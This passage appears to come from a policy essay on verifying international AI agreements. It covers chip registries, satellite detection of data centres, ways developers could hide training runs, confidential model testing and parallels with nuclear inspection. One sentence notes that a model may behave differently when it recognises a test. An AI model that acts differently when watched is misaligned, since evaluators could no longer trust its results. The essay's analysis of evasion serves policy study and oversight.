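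Repeating part of a run helps to expose a false record, and the meters can reveal a second run that the developer left out. But a developer might forge records that pass the test, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against this. The meters are also imprecise. If they were accurate to 5 per cent, a company with 600,000 chips could hide the 29,000-chip run within the margin of error.

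The chips could also keep the record themselves and sign it with a secret key built in at the factory. Many chips already have such security features, but Baker and colleagues expect determined states could break them. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. A Chinese inspector also has little reason to trust an American processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust.

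A different approach is to make large training runs impractical at most sites. Chips training a model together need to exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict the connections between chips, so a data centre could run models for customers but not train a large one.

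### Runs that nobody declares

Developers can use records to show that a run took place, but not that there were no others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this problem among the main challenges of verification. Inspectors therefore also have to look for hidden data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A row of cooling towers looks out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres. But a 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier they cite found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

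Sales records help show how many chips could be missing. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. If those chips were as fast as an H100, they could support more than thirty runs like the one above at once. A government that tried hard could perhaps conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so even the original 29,000-chip run might go undetected.

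The developer can also change the run to make it harder to catch.

| Change to the run | Chips needed | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 at one site | Notice required; satellites can probably see the site |
| A better algorithm needs a tenth of the operations | 2,900 | The run is now 10²⁵ operations, so no notice is required |
| The developer takes 300 days | 9,600 | Notice required, but the site is just under 10 megawatts |
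| Ten smaller sites share the work | 2,900 at each | Notice required, but each site uses only about 3 megawatts |
| Four cloud companies each rent out a quarter of the computing | 7,200 from each | Each company sees only a quarter of the threshold |

Better algorithms are the most serious problem because they let a developer build an equally capable model that falls below the threshold, without cheating. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more universities and small companies, as well as buildings that satellites cannot pick out. They could also try to restrict research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, but an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. Baker and colleagues accept that no threshold will work indefinitely. They see it as a way to learn what the newest models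 can do and prepare defences before others catch up, which is more modest but more realistic than trying to prevent proliferation.

Splitting a training run among sites is harder for the developer because distant chips exchange data more slowly, but engineers are getting better at it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a run between cloud companies to splitting a bank deposit to stay below the reporting limit. Banks deal with this by identifying their customers, and governments review one another's rules through the Financial Action Task Force, which is not based on a treaty. Cloud companies in Japan, Singapore and Malaysia could similarly compare large orders if their governments let them share customers' names.

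The people working on a hidden project may be the best source of information about it. The published lists of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini contain 287, 529 and 1,254 names respectively. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors hold regular private meetings with employees, so that nobody attracts attention by asking for one. An engineer in an authoritarian country would still take a great risk by speaking to foreigners, and AI is reducing the number of engineers a project needs. Governments would also continue to use their intelligence agencies, which have often alerted the IAEA to nuclear violations.

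### Models that help people make weapons

Everyone can see when a company publishes a model. The difficulty is finding out before publication whether it gives serious help with a biological or chemical weapon, and doing so without taking a copy. A hardware feature called confidential computing offers one way:

1. The developer and the testers agree on a program to run the test, and both examine its code.
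2. The developer supplies the model in encrypted form, and the testers supply their questions in the same way.
3. The hardware runs the test and releases only the result.
4. The testers keep a digital fingerprint of the model, so that anyone can later confirm that the published version is the one they tested.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software group. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the protection would probably not withstand every attack by a state.

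The United States and China could compare their methods for testing AI models without exchanging the test questions. Testers have good reason to keep the questions secret, because they could help someone make a weapon and would let a developer train its model to pass. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers shared approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover new pathogens, among the most valuable possible results of talks between the two countries.

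Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes a similar case from the Chinese side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong argues that rivals should build ways to check each other without waiting for trust, and that third parties should run tests that others can repeat. Dong also notes that a single certificate is not enough, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

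The testers would first have to remove a model's safeguards, because users can remove them too, and then decide what counts as serious help. They could not repeat the eight-week laboratory trial with novices for every model. Written tests are faster but give only indirect evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory. Detecting a secret transfer would be harder still, because the parameters of a large model fit on a few portable drives.

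### Decisions to launch nuclear weapons

A government could show inspectors at a nuclear command centre that a launch requires two people to act, but not how much those people rely on a computer's advice. A technician could also change the software after the inspectors left. Counting chips would not help, since a small model might be enough to sort warnings or recommend a response. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that researchers cannot yet examine the inner workings of advanced models reliably enough to prove anything to another party.

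A command system in which an officer decides and one in which software decides may have no physical difference that inspectors could measure. By contrast, inspectors under the US-Soviet Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they did this by measuring the neutrons the missiles' warheads gave off.

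For now, governments could at most exchange their written procedures, let the other side watch a drill, and keep one step in every launch that only a person can physically perform. Even these measures are some way off. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the November understanding will work. Weak checks matter less for this rule than for the other three, because each government has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war.

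### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can count

The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how large a gap in a country's plutonium records would matter. That amount is fairly stable because it depends on physics, whereas the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Border guards can also detect nuclear material with instruments because it is radioactive, but AI chips emit nothing that distinguishes them from other electronics.

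Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can count shells, weigh stocks and watch a government destroy them. At ordinary chemical plants, companies may cover equipment that would reveal trade secrets. Members can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined include challenge inspections. Southeast Asian governments have accepted a similar measure in the Bangkok Treaty, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

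But even counting things can fail if inspectors rely on what a country declares. In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. It now considers everything it can learn about a country, including from outside the sites the country has declared. Inspectors monitoring AI who checked only registered data centres could likewise miss unregistered ones.

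Nuclear inspection also took decades to develop. The Soviet Union long refused to admit inspectors, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that governments should build an incomplete system for AI early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if they later have the political will. On that view, a registry limited to chips would be worth having even though it could not detect a hidden model.

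### The list that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every year without inspectors. They do this under an agreement that forbids attacks on the facilities, which they signed in December 1988 and which took effect in January 1991, according to the *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

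In 2026 Indian and Pakistani diplomats exchanged lists of their countries' nuclear installations simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reported that it was the 35th exchange in a row. CGTN (2026) noted that it went ahead despite the two countries' fighting the previous year.

The agreement gives neither side a right to check the other's list, though each can compare it with its own intelligence. Governments also have some incentive to be honest, because leaving out a reactor makes it easier for the other side to bomb the site and claim not to have known what it was. But a government may think a secret weapons site is safer hidden than protected by an enemy's promise. Even a complete list of reactors would not show how many warheads a country has.

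Governments could copy the arrangement for AI by exchanging lists of their largest data centres each year and promising not to attack them with missiles or by hacking. If the lists covered data centres of 10 megawatts or more, satellites could confirm much of them without anyone visiting. Researchers estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres of this size worldwide, including those not used for AI, so the lists would be short. They would reveal little to a rival with good satellites, but would give officials a starting point when a new site appeared.

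### Which methods exist

| Method | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export documents and site visits | In use for American export controls, with limited staff |
| Chip registry and random returns | Proposed; BIS could start within about a year, but full coverage needs other governments |
| Location by signal delay | Basic version built; Nvidia is developing its own |
| Satellite images | Work well above about 10 megawatts |
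| Notice of training runs | Technically feasible; no international system |
| Repeating parts of a run | Research stage; forged records are an unsolved problem |
| Power sensors and devices on cables | Need design, testing and possibly millions of units |
| Secure records kept by chips | Limited versions exist, but states could probably break them |
| Confidential model tests | Tried on a small scale |
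| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start quickly; reliability uncertain |

Experts disagree about how soon the hardware methods could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never.

### Objections and replies

Armed forces will not want foreigners in their data centres. Inspectors could instead stay at the gate and count the chips going in and out, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates as highly feasible within two years. American and Soviet officials agreed to similar monitoring at missile sites. Counting chips at the gate would protect military secrets, but a government could still train any model it liked inside. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of chips at each site that inspectors cannot enter, and 29,000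 would already be too many for a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Software is harder to check because people can copy a model in minutes and alter it afterwards. Supporters of verification reply that inspectors should focus on the chips and the training run, which come before any copying. This is a good answer for future models, but it does not help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or with small groups that run a stolen model on a few machines. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and acknowledge that small-scale use might be dangerous too.

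Most countries in the region have neither spy satellites nor teams that can test a frontier model. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to catch China cheating and on China to catch the United States. A country such as Indonesia might reasonably worry that the two would keep quiet about violations that suited them both, or make accusations for political reasons. Smaller countries can rely less on either power by using public information. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites holding about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. A regional body could do similar work for Southeast Asia at modest cost.

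Both China and the United States fear spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its chips, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking. American companies would be just as suspicious of a Chinese device on their cables. Both sides could agree on one simple, published design for monitoring devices, take random units apart and watch the factory that makes them. Inspectors could be restricted to a few randomly chosen racks. For the most sensitive tests, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, so that each can stop the other from removing anything. These precautions would be slow and expensive, but American and Russian inspectors accepted comparable inconvenience for decades when checking weapons that both countries considered more secret than any commercial model.

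### AI as a tool for inspectors

AI could take over much of the routine work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using language models to compare licences, invoices and shipping records, which would help an agency with as few staff as BIS. Image software can search satellite pictures for cooling towers. The UN Disarmament Commission's *Chair's summary* (2025) records that several governments saw benefits in using AI to verify arms control and non-proliferation agreements.

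A more ambitious idea is to have an AI agent inspect a secret model. The two sides could put the agent on a sealed computer with the developer's code, let it ask whatever questions it needed, and allow it to report only "pass" or "fail". They would then erase it so that, unlike a human inspector, it could not remember what it saw. Both sides would first have to trust the agent, which brings back the problem of examining a model's inner workings.

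AI also helps people who want to cheat. Software can generate live video of an orderly server room, so an inspector watching remotely should ask staff to do something unpredictable, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. Inspectors will also need to be careful with their own software, because a program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 30,000 buildings would produce 300 false alarms while perhaps finding two or three real sites.

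People would have to investigate each alarm, and a government would want to know why a foreign program had flagged one of its buildings. Publishing the software and the images would let the accused country run the same test. Washington and Beijing could send such questions through the incident channel they agreed on in September, if they widened its purpose.
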